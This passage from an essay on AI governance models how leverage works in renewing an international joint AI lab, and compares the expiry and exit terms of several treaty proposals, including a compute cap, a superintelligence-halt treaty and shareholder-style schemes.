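The danger of a race makes members keener to renew, but it doesn't reduce the leader's leverage if it threatens them all equally. In the example, a race lowers each member's fallback by 12. If it lowered each fallback by 20, the surplus would rise by 24, and each member would get 8 of it, which would offset the lower fallback. The shares would still be 66, 22 and 12. If a race lowered each fallback by less than 4, no terms would suit all three and the lab would close.

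The leader loses leverage only if it would suffer more from a race than its partners would. This could happen if other countries attacked American data centres, one of the threats MacAskill lists. In the example, the United States would stop gaining from the renewal once its loss from a race reached 28.5, if the others' loss stayed at 12.

A government's bargaining position depends on how harmful it believes a race would be. If the American government thought a race would do it no harm, it would value its fallback at 70 and could hold out for 74 of the 100, leaving 18 for the Netherlands and 8 for Canada. A government that takes the risks of AI less seriously can therefore win better terms than a cautious one, and its partners may have to accept those terms to avoid a race. If the partners respond by exaggerating their own willingness to race, the treaty may lapse even though all the governments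 would be safer with it.

### Expiry and exit in other proposals

Other proposals deal with expiry and exit differently, although the two with detailed terms would limit AI instead of building it. Finke proposes a five-year cap on the computing power used in training, during which a new organisation would suggest conditions for raising the cap. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is a draft treaty with no end date. The table compares the terms of both proposals with those of the two joint labs.

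| Proposal | Purpose | Duration | Leaving early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | Joint lab with a training ban | Interim, with new terms due within five years of AGI or in 2045 | No clause |
| Finke | Cap on training | Five years, then two more if the parties agree | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) | Halt to superintelligence | Unlimited | Twelve months' notice, after extraordinary events, and loss of large chip clusters |
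| Abecassis and colleagues | Joint lab without the United States or China | None given | None given |

Finke chose four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. If a state outside the agreement began to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke also sees two problems with any fixed end date. Developers who expect the cap to end can prepare a larger effort for the day after, and lobbyists know when to press governments not to renew.

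The agreement ends if the parties agree neither on conditions for raising the cap nor on a two-year extension. The bargaining models suggest that this favors a state that wants to train without limits, because it only has to refuse, while the cautious states must find terms it will accept. Finke mentions that a chosen group of members could have the power to move the agreement to its next phase. This would stop a single state from blocking the move, but only if that state were outside the group.

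The superintelligence treaty makes threatening to leave much less attractive. A departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently unusable. It could still face sanctions, sabotage or even military action if it tried to build superintelligence. A leading developer that gave up its chips would have few alternatives, so it could not demand much for staying. But it would be difficult to persuade that developer to sign. MacAskill's plan gives the United States a majority of the votes because he thinks it would refuse a project that was not in its interests.

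The lab that Abecassis and colleagues propose would avoid an American veto by leaving the United States out. If the lab lapsed, its members would be in more equal positions, because none of them could stay at the frontier alone. But the lab would rely on chips from American companies, so Washington could still threaten its work. Bostrom's proposal would avoid renewal talks by having a company develop AGI and letting investors around the world buy shares. An unhappy shareholder can normally sell without closing the company, although a government that sold its shares would give up its votes.
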